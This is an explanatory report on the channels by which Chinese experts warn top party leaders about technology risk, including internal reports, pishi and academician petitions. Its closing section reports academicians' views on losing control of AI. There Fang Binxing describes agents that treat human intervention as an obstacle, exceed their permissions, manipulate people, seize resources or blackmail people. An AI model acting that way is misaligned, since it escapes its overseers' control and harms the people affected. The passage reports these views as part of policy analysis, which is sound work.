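# How expert warnings about technology risk reach China's top leadership

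## Who decides on technology in China, and how can an expert reach them?

Communist Party leaders make the main decisions on technology in China, and government ministries carry them out. A scientist or policy scholar can warn those leaders about the dangers of a new technology in a few established ways: a restricted written report, a letter from a senior member of the scientific academies, the work of a think tank close to the party or state, or a lecture to the leadership. Some Chinese experts now use their standing to warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass death or escape human control. Nearly all communication between experts and leaders is secret, so outsiders know much more about the channels than about what is said through them.

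### The institutions at the top

Party officials outrank their government counterparts at every level, from small towns to the capital, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. Xi Jinping has headed the party as general secretary since 2012. He also chairs the commission that commands the armed forces and serves as state president, a position with limited duties. He took a third five-year term as party leader in 2022, and observers widely expect him to secure a fourth in 2027, as ABC News reported in *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). An expert who hopes to persuade China's top leader will therefore probably be dealing with Xi into the early 2030s.

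The party's Central Committee has 205 seats and meets in full only once or twice in most years. Between meetings, two smaller groups of its members hold power. The larger, the Political Bureau, or Politburo, had 23 members in March 2026. That fell to 22 in October, when the Central Committee promoted General Zhang Shengmin to it and confirmed the expulsion of Zhang Youxia and Ma Xingrui, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026). Seven Politburo members form the Standing Committee, the country's highest decision-making body. Xi chairs its meetings and sets their agendas, according to the Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, and past meetings have dealt with COVID-19, natural disasters, economic policy and the five-year plans.

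What these people read depends heavily on the General Office, the Central Committee's secretariat. The political scientist Wen-Hsuan Tsai describes its work in *The authority, functions and political intrigues of the General Office* (2026). Its staff arrange the leaders' meetings, gather and process information for them, run their encrypted telephone lines and follow up their instructions. One of its bureaus takes in reports from the provinces around the clock and limits how many they may send. The southern region of Guangxi, for example, may normally send two items a day. Cai Qi, who ranks fifth in the party, has directed the office since March 2023. Unusually, he already sat on the Standing Committee when he took the job, and Tsai expects the office to become more powerful under him. Each top leader also has a private office, often run by a political secretary who is the first point of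 contact for anyone trying to approach the leader, as Tsai explains in *Lifting the veil on the CCP's personal secretary (mishu) system* (2026).

Xi has also changed where decisions are made. The party has long used "leading small groups", committees that bring several ministries together under one senior figure, and it has upgraded the most important of them to commissions. Xi heads those for reform, cyberspace, national security and finance. Tsai argues in *Integrated fragmentation and the role of leading small groups in Chinese politics* (2026) that this has moved authority away from the Politburo. A general secretary who brought a proposal to the Politburo had to negotiate with all the other members of the Standing Committee, whereas in a commission Xi faces two or three of them, who sit as his deputies. As evidence, Tsai notes that the reform commission reviewed fifteen documents at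 its first meeting in March 2018, while the Politburo reviewed one at its meeting the following month. One pair of meetings is weak evidence for such a large claim, though the list of commissions Xi chairs also supports it. The arrangement puts anyone with an unfamiliar warning at a disadvantage because, as Tsai observes, matters outside a group's remit easily drop off the agenda.

More than one of these bodies is responsible for AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which serves the cyberspace commission, is the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party created in 2023, is responsible for research policy. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024) describes it as a decision-making body at Standing Committee level, with the whole Ministry of Science and Technology as its executive office. According to Goodrich's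 *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (2024), that office also sends reports on scientific developments at home and abroad to the commission's members and to ministries, so it could itself be a route for a technical warning.

The science commission's chairman is Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and the only trained engineer on the Standing Committee. In *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body*, Zheng took the appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more power. If so, he delegated it to a close aide. Ding became head of Xi's private office in 2013 and ran the General Office from 2017 to 2023, so he used to manage the documents that reached Xi's desk. He also hears from outsiders. In October 2026 he discussed the development and governance of AI with the foreign executives and scholars who advise Tsinghua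 University's business school, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

### Four ways to reach them

The most heavily used channel is the internal reference report, or neican, a restricted report written for officials. The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* says these reports are attractive because they can go directly to decision-makers instead of up through the bureaucracy. Experts or their institutions usually start the process, but their choice of subject is limited. Melbourne Asia Review's *Does academic opinion matter?*, based on interviews with party officials, scholars and university administrators, reports that the General Office accepts only practical and urgent topics that the leaders favour.

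Academicians, the elected members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, hold the highest title a Chinese scientist can have. On their own initiative, they can write to a leader in their own names or send a report through their academy. They also meet the leaders in person. In July 2026, Ding addressed the general assemblies of both academies and urged their members to use AI to speed up research, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026). But the leader does the speaking at such meetings, so a scientist with a warning has to deliver it another way.

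Either a think tank or the leadership can make the first approach. In 2015 the party's Publicity Department set up 25 "national high-level" think tanks whose reports go straight to the General Office. Mokry (2025), in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, found that experts' influence depended on how close they were to the party-state and how clearly the leadership signalled that it wanted advice. Institutes in Shanghai and Guangdong with weak ties to the centre helped shape policy on global economic governance when demand for advice was high, while well-connected scholars had some effect even when demand was low. Her cases all come from foreign policy, so it is plausible but not established that advice on AI works the same way.

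Only the leadership can call a study session, a Politburo meeting on one subject that usually includes an expert's lecture and closing remarks by the general secretary. Scholars cannot apply to give the lecture. Xi presided over a session on AI on 31 October 2018, where he called the technology a strategic question for China and said the country had to seize the chance of a new industrial transformation. Qianlong's *人工智能发展的中国之道* (2026) reprints his words.

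### What counts as a catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because of the system's own behaviour. Misuse would include a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, whatever its makers intended.

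Chinese officials more often talk about other dangers: content that threatens political stability, data leaks, and cyberattacks. These can do serious harm, but the authorities can normally respond afterwards by deleting the content, punishing the company or repairing the network. The categories sometimes overlap. An AI system that broke into other computers on its own would be a problem for cybersecurity officials and also an early sign of lost control.

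Both kinds appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration released in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in the framework. The drafters included the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive data on such weapons out of training data. For loss of control, they suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. But the framework is not binding, and it doesn't show how the party ranks these risks. The binding rules give a better idea of its priorities. Sheehan and Singer find that the main motive for those rules has been control over politically sensitive content, with data privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

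Vocabulary makes the distinction harder to apply. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who calls for AI *anquan* may have censorship, hackers or uncontrollable AI in mind. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly China and others must improve measures to prevent loss of control. Xinhua's *促进共同繁荣 维护共同安全* (2026) reports the remark without defining "loss of control", which could mean that regulators can't keep up with the technology or that nobody can switch a system off. A general reference to AI risk is therefore poor evidence that anyone has warned the leaders of a catastrophe, and much weaker evidence than a text that names weapons of mass destruction or systems that escape human command.

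### The five steps a warning must pass

Whichever channel an expert uses, a warning has to get through five steps before it changes anything. Outsiders can see some of these steps far better than others.

1. An expert writes the warning. The document itself is normally restricted, but its author may publish a milder version or make the same argument in an interview. Universities also report totals. They submitted 8,878 advisory reports to party and government bodies in 2012 and 44,874 in 2021, according to Melbourne Asia Review. The totals do not show how many concerned AI.

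2. Gatekeepers let it through. These may be the expert's own institution, the General Office or a leader's secretary. Universities counted 21,967 of their 2021 reports as "adopted", just under half, but the figure covers local party committees as well as central ones. The individual gatekeepers are mostly anonymous, and Tsai could put names to only some of Xi's secretaries.

3. A leader reads it. This is the least visible step. A study session is the exception, because the readout, Xinhua's official summary of the meeting, confirms that the Politburo sat through a lecture on the subject. With a written report, outsiders can usually only work backwards from what the leader did next.

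4. The leader marks it with an instruction. Such a note is a pishi, a comment on the document that expresses the leader's attitude, approves a course of action or assigns the matter to particular officials, as the China Media Project's *Written Comments* defines it. The text stays confidential. News that one exists often gets out all the same, since it is worth a good deal to the author: some research organisations pay up to 100,000 yuan for a report that earns a pishi from a Standing Committee member, when the average academic earned between 117,000 and 140,000 yuan in 2021.

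5. Officials act on it. New laws, agencies, budgets and technical standards are often public, which makes this the easiest step to observe. It is also the hardest to trace back to a particular warning. A pishi does not guarantee any change in policy, and a change in policy may have had several causes.

Because a pishi brings rewards, authors and their employers have good reason to mention reports that receive one, but not reports that a secretary sets aside. The known cases therefore make the channels look more effective than they are.

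Where nobody can observe a step in the process, researchers study official wording and its timing instead. RAND's *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* describes how Party leaders argue over new set phrases in internal documents and release them once they can present a consensus. Lower officials then repeat the phrases word for word to show their loyalty. The first appearance of a phrase such as "loss of control" in a leader's speech may therefore reflect a real decision, but later repetition by provincial officials adds almost no further evidence of one.

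Mokry traces particular ideas from experts' writings into official statements. This method can show that an expert proposed an idea before the leadership adopted it, but it is harder to show that the expert caused the adoption. Scholars watch funding calls and speeches for hints of what the leadership wants, and one who senses a change coming may write a paper that later seems to have prompted it. On AI, the scholar and the official may also have taken the idea from the same foreign debate. Such tracing becomes persuasive when more direct evidence supports it, such as a published letter, a named lecturer or an official's own account of who gave the advice.

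The lack of a published pishi on AI catastrophe is weak evidence that no leader ever wrote one, because even a commission at the top of the party can work for a long time with little public trace. The science commission held its first meeting in 2023, and the public learned of it from a post on a ministry website that went unnoticed until state media picked it up, the South China Morning Post reported. Ding's name came out as the commission's head more than a year after it was created. In September 2024 Goodrich could still find almost no public reference to its work on AI, though he thought it was almost certainly active in that area behind closed doors.

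## How do internal reference reports reach the top leaders?

Restricted reports for China's leaders are about as old as the People's Republic, and they began as journalism. Xinhua reporters wrote news for the public and franker reports for officials, which the agency printed in a bulletin called *Neibu Cankao* ("Internal Reference"). In 1953 the Central Committee asked for reports on errors in carrying out party policy, the population's complaints and political mood, natural disasters, counter-revolutionary activity, and anything else unsuitable for open reporting. According to Schoenhals's *Elite Information in China* (1985), reporters had to stick to facts, without giving opinions or asking the authorities to act. They also had to show provincial leaders any report on problems in the province's work before sending it to Beijing. In *Eyes Only* (2025), Dimitrov analysed 3,612 issues from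 1949 to 1964 and found news of famine, shortages, corruption and ethnic unrest, at a time when the *People's Daily* was praising the party's achievements.

Mao Zedong read Xinhua's bulletins every day and sometimes felt misled by them. In February 1959 he told provincial and municipal party secretaries that *Neibu Cankao* had exaggerated the unrest at Peking University two years earlier. He said the reports had frightened him, and suggested that this was part of the reason for the Anti-Rightist Campaign, the 1957 purge of intellectuals and other critics. In 1962 he objected to favourable reports on farming experiments known as responsibility systems, and forbade Xinhua to publish more of them. Schoenhals thinks he feared the reports would win over his colleagues. An alarming report could thus help push the top leader into drastic action on poor information, and he could keep a subject out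 of the bulletin.

In January 1985 Wang Zhaoguo, then director of the General Office, set up the reporting network that exists today. It connects the party centre with ministries and provincial committees, and until the early 2010s almost everyone who wrote for it worked for the party or the government. Zhao (2022) explains in *Dig Deep and Reach Wide* that leaders then turned to academics, who had less to protect, because local governments kept bad news from Beijing and ministries' research institutes slanted their advice towards their own ministry's interests.

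### From an expert's argument to a short brief

In 2013 a ministry asked a scholar whom Zhao later interviewed to turn one of her books into a 3,000-word report. She was busy and told the officials to do it themselves, not realizing that they were asking for a neican. Politburo members have since written pishi on several of her reports.

The people who write internal reference reports (neican) now include Xinhua reporters, officials in ministries and party research offices, think-tank staff, academics, and researchers at large private companies. Officials commission some reports, and writers send in others unasked. A neican describes a problem, proposes a solution and names the people or agencies who should carry it out. It is normally no longer than about 6,000 words, while the national office that oversees social science research asks for reports of about 150,000. It needs no literature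 review or theory and little supporting evidence. A leaked party directive from 2011 also calls for a clear and objective style, without the metaphors and analogies that journalists may use in public.

This format suits a problem that an official can check, such as a polluted river or a failing bank. It probably works poorly for a warning about losing control of AI. The case for taking that danger seriously rests on a chain of reasoning about how future AI systems might behave, and the author has to cut most of that reasoning to make room for the recommendation. An official who is new to the subject then sees an extreme-sounding claim and has little means of judging it.

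Officials also want to know what a proposal will cost. Jiang Xiaojuan left academia in 2004 for the research office of the State Council, China's cabinet, and became the council's deputy secretary-general in 2011. In *How Do Elite CCP Decisions Really Get Made?*, she complains that scholars spend too much time on principles and too little on measurement. Early in her government career, she showed a leader a paper with detailed calculations on the financing of social security reform. The leader wished for more papers like it, because starting such a reform without clear accounts would be irresponsible.

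In her experience, policymakers listen when most scholars firmly agree. That happened in 1999, when hundreds of reports on state-owned enterprises reached the team drafting a party decision on reforming them. A single specialist can also influence officials who are unsure of the facts. Her example is Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, who analysed academic dishonesty when the government could not tell how serious the problem was. Officials may well be as unsure about AI catastrophe, which would give a trusted specialist a chance to influence them. But nobody can estimate that risk the way an economist estimates the cost of a pension scheme, and AI experts are far from unanimous about it.

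### Who selects a report and who receives it

An author can send a finished report to several places. The scholar who turned down the ministry has heard from her provincial and city governments and from Xinhua, and prefers to write for Xinhua. The party office in Shenzhen accepts manuscripts from anyone, and its editors score them against secret standards. Officials from Hangzhou and Beijing each look for authors in the other city.

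Local party committees compete to supply reports because the General Office ranks them by the information they provide. Since a national forum in 2019, it has given the ranking much more weight, and a low place can harm a local leader's chances of promotion. The committees pass this pressure down to their departments. Under a 2012 scheme in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, every department had to submit at least twenty items a month. The city awarded 5 points for an item that its own information office accepted, 25 for one that the General Office accepted, and 30 for one that received a pishi (a written comment) from a central leader. This competition makes academics valuable to local officials. Some scholars estimate that in the most successful cities, including Hangzhou and Shenzhen, academics write up to half of the reports that earn a pishi.

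Many of the reports meant for the top leaders go to the General Office's Secretarial Bureau. Provincial party offices send theirs over confidential lines, and Xinhua contributes material every day. According to *The authority, functions and political intrigues of the General Office*, the General Office also had more than 200 "reporting points" in local departments, companies and schools in 2017, and informants can use these points to bypass their own superiors. The General Office's staff then select and edit material and circulate it in the office's own restricted journals.

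Officials classify restricted bulletins at four levels, each with a smaller readership than the last: *neibu* (internal), *mimi* (confidential), *jimi* (secret) and *juemi* (top secret). Xinhua issued *Neibu Cankao* at the secret level, originally for members of the Central Committee and of the provincial party standing committees. Top-secret material generally goes only to Politburo members and provincial party secretaries, according to Dimitrov. The same people often write for both the public and the restricted press, and editors decide which should carry a story. Some bulletins cover a special subject. For instance, a Xinhua weekly that leaked in 2014 covered opinion on the Chinese internet, including the most frequent searches and the most viewed videos.

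These bulletins pass through a personal secretary before they reach the leader. The secretary's influence depends on the leader's habits. *Lifting the veil on the CCP's personal secretary (mishu) system* gives the example of two former premiers: Li Peng delegated a great deal to his political secretary, while Zhu Rongji preferred to do the work himself. Xi has given his political secretary much more power than his predecessor, Hu Jintao, did. The secretary's opinion of an expert's unfamiliar warning may therefore matter more now than it would have twenty years ago.

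A few people bypass the selection process. Leaders correspond with acquaintances from earlier posts, including farmers, teachers, intellectuals and retired officials, and the Secretarial Bureau must deliver their letters unopened. Xi reportedly still hears from Jiang Yinxiang, a farmer he met while in charge of Zhejiang province.

### How a pishi turns a report into work

Central leaders wrote pishi on 1,460 Xinhua reports in 2005 (four a day) and on 4,557 in 2011 (more than twelve a day). Dimitrov took these totals from Xinhua's yearbooks and finds that leaders have paid even more attention to these reports since 2011. The totals cover all central leaders together and leave out reports from other sources.

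The top leader comments on far fewer reports. An official told Zhao that the General Office receives tens of thousands of reports a year and that the "core leader" (Xi) writes on a few hundred of them. If that loose estimate is right, he comments on roughly one report in a hundred. Universities report a much higher acceptance rate, which also counts local agencies, but it fell to 42.9 per cent in 2018. One interviewee in Melbourne Asia Review said that leaders were becoming "increasingly cautious in giving pishi".

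Once a leader has written on a report, it has the status of a policy document under the bureaucracy's internal rules, and officials must give the matter priority. After Xi wrote a pishi on poverty in southern Jiangxi province in 2011, the year before he became party leader, thirty-one ministries sent teams to investigate, and central funding followed. In 2018 he wrote on a report by a private think tank in Shenzhen, which the city's party office had forwarded. An interviewee told Zhao that the report helped to set the basic terms of the development plan for the Greater Bay Area, which links Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macau. Reports by private think tanks rarely reach Xi or influence a major plan in this way.

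The effect of a pishi depends heavily on its wording. One scholar received pishi on two reports. In one, the leader asked for the report to go to a named colleague and told a particular department to deal with the problem, and ministries quickly began an investigation. In the other, the leader asked "the relevant departments" to study the report, and little happened.

Outsiders seldom learn which kind of pishi a report received. In the early 2010s several scholars posted the texts of their pishi online, and the authorities reportedly responded by classifying such texts. Without the text, it is hard to judge a warning's influence. News that Xi had written on a report about AI catastrophe would mean a great deal if he had ordered a named ministry to act, but very little if he had asked officials to study the subject.

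### What authors earn and how it affects their advice

In some universities' appraisals, a pishi from a Standing Committee member counts for about as much as an article in a top-quarter international social science journal, and acceptance of a report by the General Office counts for about as much as an article in a second-quarter one. Some institutions pay between 13,000 and 30,000 yuan for a report that the General Office or its State Council counterpart accepts, even if it receives no pishi. Since 2014, a pishi from a minister or a more senior leader has also allowed scholars to skip a lengthy peer review by the national social science fund. In 2018 the education ministry made pishi a criterion for the Changjiang Scholar title, a national award for academics.

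University leaders benefit too, because their superiors count pishi when assessing them. An administrator told Zhao that after 2014 the head of one university began listing its neican in the annual report to the education ministry. Some universities also coach neican authors. Peking University (2022) describes a meeting in June 2021 where 39 representatives of its area studies centres joined senior staff to discuss how to write better internal reports.

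Most of these rewards began in the social sciences. But in 2020, the education ministry reduced the weight of articles in journals listed by the Science Citation Index and banned cash awards for them. Zhao takes this as a sign that the party wants more reports from natural scientists. The change would also give computer scientists who study AI more reason to write such reports.

The rewards also give scholars more reason to write about subjects that leaders already favour. A scholar has much more to gain from writing about loss of control after Xi has mentioned it than from warning about it years earlier.

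The effect on tone is less clear. Party officials expect franker criticism in restricted reports than in public writing, and exempt authors from some of the usual censorship. Zhao concludes that if a report displeases a leader, the worst its author is likely to suffer is never receiving a pishi from that leader. But local officials can get angry when a scholar reports their failings to Beijing, and may suggest that the scholar avoid certain issues. Zhao's evidence comes from eighteen people found through personal connections and referrals, and anyone officials had punished for a report would have been hard to find that way. Jiang has noticed experts with clear opinions becoming hesitant in public, and connects this with the criticism they now receive from ordinary people. Some may be blunter in a report the public will never see.

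### Two reports on the economy

The political scientist Wang Shaoguang has described six cases in which experts influenced policy through restricted reports or similar approaches to the leadership. Two began with letters from scientists. Xinhua carried the reports in two others, and Wang co-wrote one of those reports. The East is Read published his account in English.

In 1987 Wang Jian, a deputy researcher at the state planning commission's economic institute, submitted a report through Xinhua on China's place in the world economy. He proposed opening the coastal regions further and building up a large processing industry there that would import and export on a large scale. In January 1988 Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, called for bolder and faster opening of the coast. The Politburo approved a coastal development strategy on 6 February. The State Council held a conference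 on it on 4 March and issued a circular extending the coastal open zones on 18 March. The expansion covered 140 cities and counties and brought the population of the open areas to 160 million.

The circular came quickly, less than three months after Deng's call. The dates of the public decisions support Wang Shaoguang's sequence of events, but they don't show how much the report contributed. The circular enlarged zones that already existed, so the leaders had committed themselves to opening parts of the coast before they read the report. Wang Jian may have given them a reason to go further and faster.

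Wang Shaoguang wrote the 1993 report on "state capacity" with the economist Hu Angang while Wang was teaching at Yale University. State capacity is broadly a government's ability to carry out its decisions, and it depends heavily on revenue. Xinhua published the report internally in mid-June. By Wang's account, top decision-makers paid it close attention and used it as a reference for later fiscal and tax reforms, and six of its seven recommendations became policy. Hu became a regular adviser, whom leaders often invited to discuss policy.

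Wang is assessing his own success here. Counting adopted recommendations also credits the reports with measures that finance officials may have wanted anyway. All six of his cases are successes, so they don't show how often such reports fail.

Both reports also had advantages that a warning about AI would lack. Wang Jian offered the leaders economic growth, and Hu and Wang offered them a stronger state. An expert who asks Xi to restrict AI is asking him to hold back a technology he considers strategic for China. The expert's report also has to compete for his attention with many more reports than it would have in 1987 or 1993.

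## What have academicians' petitions achieved, and what do academicians say about AI?

Academicians send China's leaders far fewer reports than other scholars do. Members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced nearly 400 reports and proposals in about ten years, according to *试谈中国科学院学部的初心使命及其历史贡献* (2025) by Wang Yangzong, director of the academy's history centre. China's universities submitted more than a hundred times as many in 2021 alone. An academician's report also carries the name of a scientist whom the leaders may already know.

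### What the title gives a scientist

The Chinese Academy of Sciences elects new academicians every two years, and they keep the title for life. In April 1955 Liu Shaoqi, then one of the party's top leaders, chaired the Politburo meeting that examined the first list of members. He insisted that party members earn their places through scholarship rather than rank. Candidates now need votes from two-thirds of participating members.

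A 1981 charter also made the members' assembly the academy's highest decision-making body. In January 1984 the party leadership made the assembly the state's highest advisory body on science and technology instead, so the members lost authority over the academy's affairs and took on a duty to advise. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which opened in 1994, has a similar duty. It ranks as a ministry and answers directly to the State Council, and its official tasks include submitting reports and proposals on major engineering questions, according to its published accounts (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2023).

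Wang Yangzong writes that academicians have little formal power but considerable hidden power. Institutions invite them onto panels that award grants, approve projects and judge prizes, because a famous name makes the decision look sound. The public has complained about these privileges, and in 2022 a commission under Xi adopted reforms meant to make the title scholarly and honorary again. An academician worried about AI can use this influence without reaching a top leader, for instance by arguing on a grants panel for more safety research.

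The title of academician offers limited protection. Since 2014, the charters of both academies have allowed them to expel a member for breaking the law or harming the national interest (China News Service, *两院修章程立新规*, 2014). In a politically sensitive case, party officials would presumably decide what the national interest was.

### How an academy produces a report

Some of the academies' advice begins with a government request. The rest comes from projects an academy starts itself and from members' suggestions, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Consultation and Evaluation*. A team with a budget usually writes a consulting report, while a few members can write a proposal on their own.

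The engineering academy's procedure is easier to follow because it has published its rules. Its party group approves the annual budget, and the central government pays. Under the academy's *中国工程院科技战略咨询项目管理办法* (2025), the divisions, which group members by field, help draw up a list of suggested topics. They also review applications and check progress. A research team then does the work at a host institution, and the academy's strategic consulting centre organises the final evaluation. Under the *中国工程院院士科技咨询工作管理规定* (2025), which covers all such work, advice should serve decision-makers and be "moderately ahead" of its time.

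A warning sent through this process has an institution's backing, which an ordinary professor's report lacks. But it also has to satisfy other members, some of whom may build AI systems or doubt that such systems are dangerous. The process probably favours moderate claims that a whole division can accept. An academician who writes directly to a leader doesn't need other members' agreement, but gives up the institution's backing.

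The Chinese Academy of Sciences publishes some of its advice years later. Its *中国科学院院士咨询建议·第十九辑* (2026) contains 33 reports and proposals on subjects from graphene to flood control. For one of them, the academy set up a project in April 2017 under academician Rao Zihe to study basic research funding. The team used questionnaires, site visits, case studies and comparisons with other countries.

In another, written in 2020, the mathematician Peng Shige and colleagues warned that new financial technology was making risks harder to see and quicker to spread. More than ten local financial regulators had built their monitoring systems with companies such as Ant and Tencent, which were themselves large financial technology businesses. Peng and his colleagues feared that the regulators would become dependent on these companies. In seven pages, they described five problems and made five recommendations.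 One was to create a committee under the State Council's financial stability body, and they named nine institutions that should sit on it. They also cited a speech by Xi on blockchain to support their call for more research. A report on AI risk could follow the same plan by describing a danger, proposing a body to deal with it and quoting Xi to show that he was already thinking about the subject.

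Outsiders can see little of the last stage, when the academy sends a finished report to the Central Committee, the State Council or a ministry. Wang Yangzong says that leaders and ministries have paid attention to the reports of the past decade, but he names no leader or specific report. He gives much stronger evidence of influence for the 1980s and early 1990s.

### The letters of 1984 and 1986

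China joined the Antarctic Treaty in June 1983. Because it had no research station on the continent, it could attend the treaty's meetings but not vote. On 7 February 1984, 32 scientists who had just received a national award for fieldwork sent the Central Committee and the State Council a letter titled "Marching to Antarctica". The signatories, who included Sun Honglie, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asked for a station and 110 million yuan over ten years.

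Five senior figures wrote pishi on the letter, including Premier Zhao Ziyang and the future premier Li Peng, according to Wang Shaoguang's account in The East is Read. The station was not expected to bring a quick economic return, and China was short of money, but the leaders approved it with a smaller budget than the scientists had wanted. The Great Wall Station opened in February 1985, about a year after the letter.

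The better-known letter came two years later, on 3 March 1986, when four members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences proposed that China track and research the strategic technologies that other countries were developing, and build up its own high-tech sector faster. The United States had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend itself against nuclear missiles, in 1983, and European governments had started a joint technology programme called Eureka in 1985. All four scientists had worked on China's weapons or space programmes. Wang Ganchang, a nuclear physicist, had helped to develop China's first atomic bomb, and Wang Daheng had founded the field of optical engineering in China. Chen Fangyun had designed the country's first satellite tracking system, and Yang Jiachi, an expert in automatic control, had worked on its first satellite.

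The two historical accounts differ slightly. Wang Yangzong says the four men submitted the letter to Deng Xiaoping, while Wang Shaoguang says they submitted it to the Central Committee. Neither explains who brought it to Deng's attention. The lesson for a scientist with a warning today would be quite different if the letter reached Deng through a personal contact rather than a well-run secretariat.

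Deng's pishi was unusually direct. In The East is Read's translation, he called the proposal "a matter of swift decision-making without any delays". Over the next six months, the Central Committee and the State Council brought together more than 200 experts to turn the proposal into a plan. After three rounds of scientific and technical assessment, the leadership approved the plan as the National High-Tech R&D Program. It became known as the 863 Program, after the year and month of the letter, and supported Chinese high technology for the next two decades.

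The letter's role is easier to trace than in most cases of expert influence, because the proposal has a date and named authors, Deng responded to it in writing, and the government's planning followed from his response. The state might still have started something similar without the letter, since the foreign programmes were public knowledge.

Two further petitions led to new institutions. In 1981, 89 members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked for a national fund for basic research. The academy set one up the following year, and it grew into the National Natural Science Foundation in 1986. In 1992 six members, including Wang Daheng, asked for an academy of engineering, and China founded one two years later. But members had repeatedly suggested such an academy since soon after 1979, so even eminent scientists with a popular request sometimes waited more than a decade.

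All four petitions asked the state to build something, which is easier to grant than a request to stop something. A new programme brings money and jobs to people who will then defend it, and a leader can open the station or praise the results. A leader who stops a project makes opponents at once, and nobody sees the disaster that the decision may have prevented. The 1986 letter also benefited from international competition, since it called for China to keep up with its rivals.

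Academicians do sometimes ask for restraint. One of the 33 papers in the 2026 collection calls for tighter supervision of assisted reproduction, and academicians have also opposed particular dams and nuclear plants, with mixed results. Warnings about a danger can also succeed. By 2006, members in the life sciences had written a series of reports on AIDS, and the academy says many of their recommendations became part of national policy. But AIDS was already killing people in China by then, and the recommended measures did not require the country to give up a strategic technology.

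A petition about AI could avoid some of this difficulty by asking for new institutions too, such as laboratories to test dangerous systems or a body that could shut them down. Xi could approve these without slowing development much. But they would protect people only if the new body had the authority to stop a powerful company or a military project, which would be harder to obtain.

### What academicians have said about AI

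Gao Wen, a member of the engineering academy who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, was among the first to write about the dangers of very advanced systems. In 2021 he and six co-authors, including Huang Tiejun of Peking University, published a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They identified three sources of risk: people cannot interpret the models, the algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a machine's "consciousness" may be uncontrollable. They recommended research into how the systems work, ways to align and control them, and common standards for their design, training, data and security.

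The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the 2021 paper as one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of AGI, and a confused one. In one place the paper calls for a machine to develop humanlike consciousness, apparently meaning an ability to learn new skills efficiently. Elsewhere it says consciousness is what would allow a machine to escape control. It calls evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by repeated variation and selection, a "feasible route" to giving machines human values. A paragraph later it says that recreating human values this way would be extremely difficult, and proposes simulating an entire human brain instead. An official deciding what to do next would have found little guidance in the paper.

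Zhang Bo, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped to found Tsinghua University's AI research group in 1978. At an internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines became about as clever as humans, but that "we have already lost control" while they were still rudimentary. He meant that engineers could not reliably control how neural networks behave. The dangers he stressed at the time included fraud with faked video and audio, and he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons.

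On other occasions, Zhang has said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them in intelligence, and has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". He wants strict evaluation, supervision from research through to use, and international cooperation. He also believes that a machine needs some freedom to be intelligent, and so cannot be completely obedient. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise safety. But his basic concern about neural networks is common among researchers who have no such interest.

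Fang Binxing argues that a machine could resist people without being conscious. Fang, a member of the engineering academy, is best known abroad for helping to build China's internet censorship system, so he is hard to dismiss as a critic of the state. In a speech on 20 November 2026, he said there was no evidence that AI has self-awareness or feelings. But he said an agent, an AI system that plans and acts by itself, may give more weight to its goal than to the limits people set. It will then treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get round it by exceeding its permissions, manipulating people or seizing resources.

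He blamed reinforcement learning, a method of training that rewards a system for its results. In his view this weakens safety limits, because the system learns to care about the outcome and not about how it gets there. As evidence, he cited experiments in which agents broke out of their restrictions or blackmailed people. Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) reports the four rules he proposed:

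- AI may plan for itself, but not rewrite its ultimate goals.
- It may improve itself, but not approve its own evolution.
- It may use resources, but not set up a self-sustaining cycle of expansion.
- It may use tools, but not widen its own permissions.

Fang's argument is the most useful of these for a policymaker because it relies on behaviour that engineers can already test for. If loss of control depended on machines becoming conscious, an official could reasonably put the matter off until somebody showed that they were conscious. Regulators could turn Fang's rules into requirements, but the rules don't explain how to make a highly capable system obey them, which is the unsolved technical problem.

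His formal advice elsewhere is narrower. *人工智能韧性研究现状及展望* (Li Mohan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), published in an engineering policy journal, covers how AI in critical infrastructure can withstand attacks and recover from failures. It recommends a national framework, more realistic tests and more work on the resilience of large models.

Among academicians, Andrew Yao has given the strongest public warnings about AI. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a professor at Tsinghua, and he won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Shortly before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, he and other Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement that advanced AI would pose an "existential risk to humanity" in the coming decades. They called for an international regulator, compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, and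 procedures for shutting them down immediately. They also wanted developers to spend 30 per cent of their research budgets on safety.

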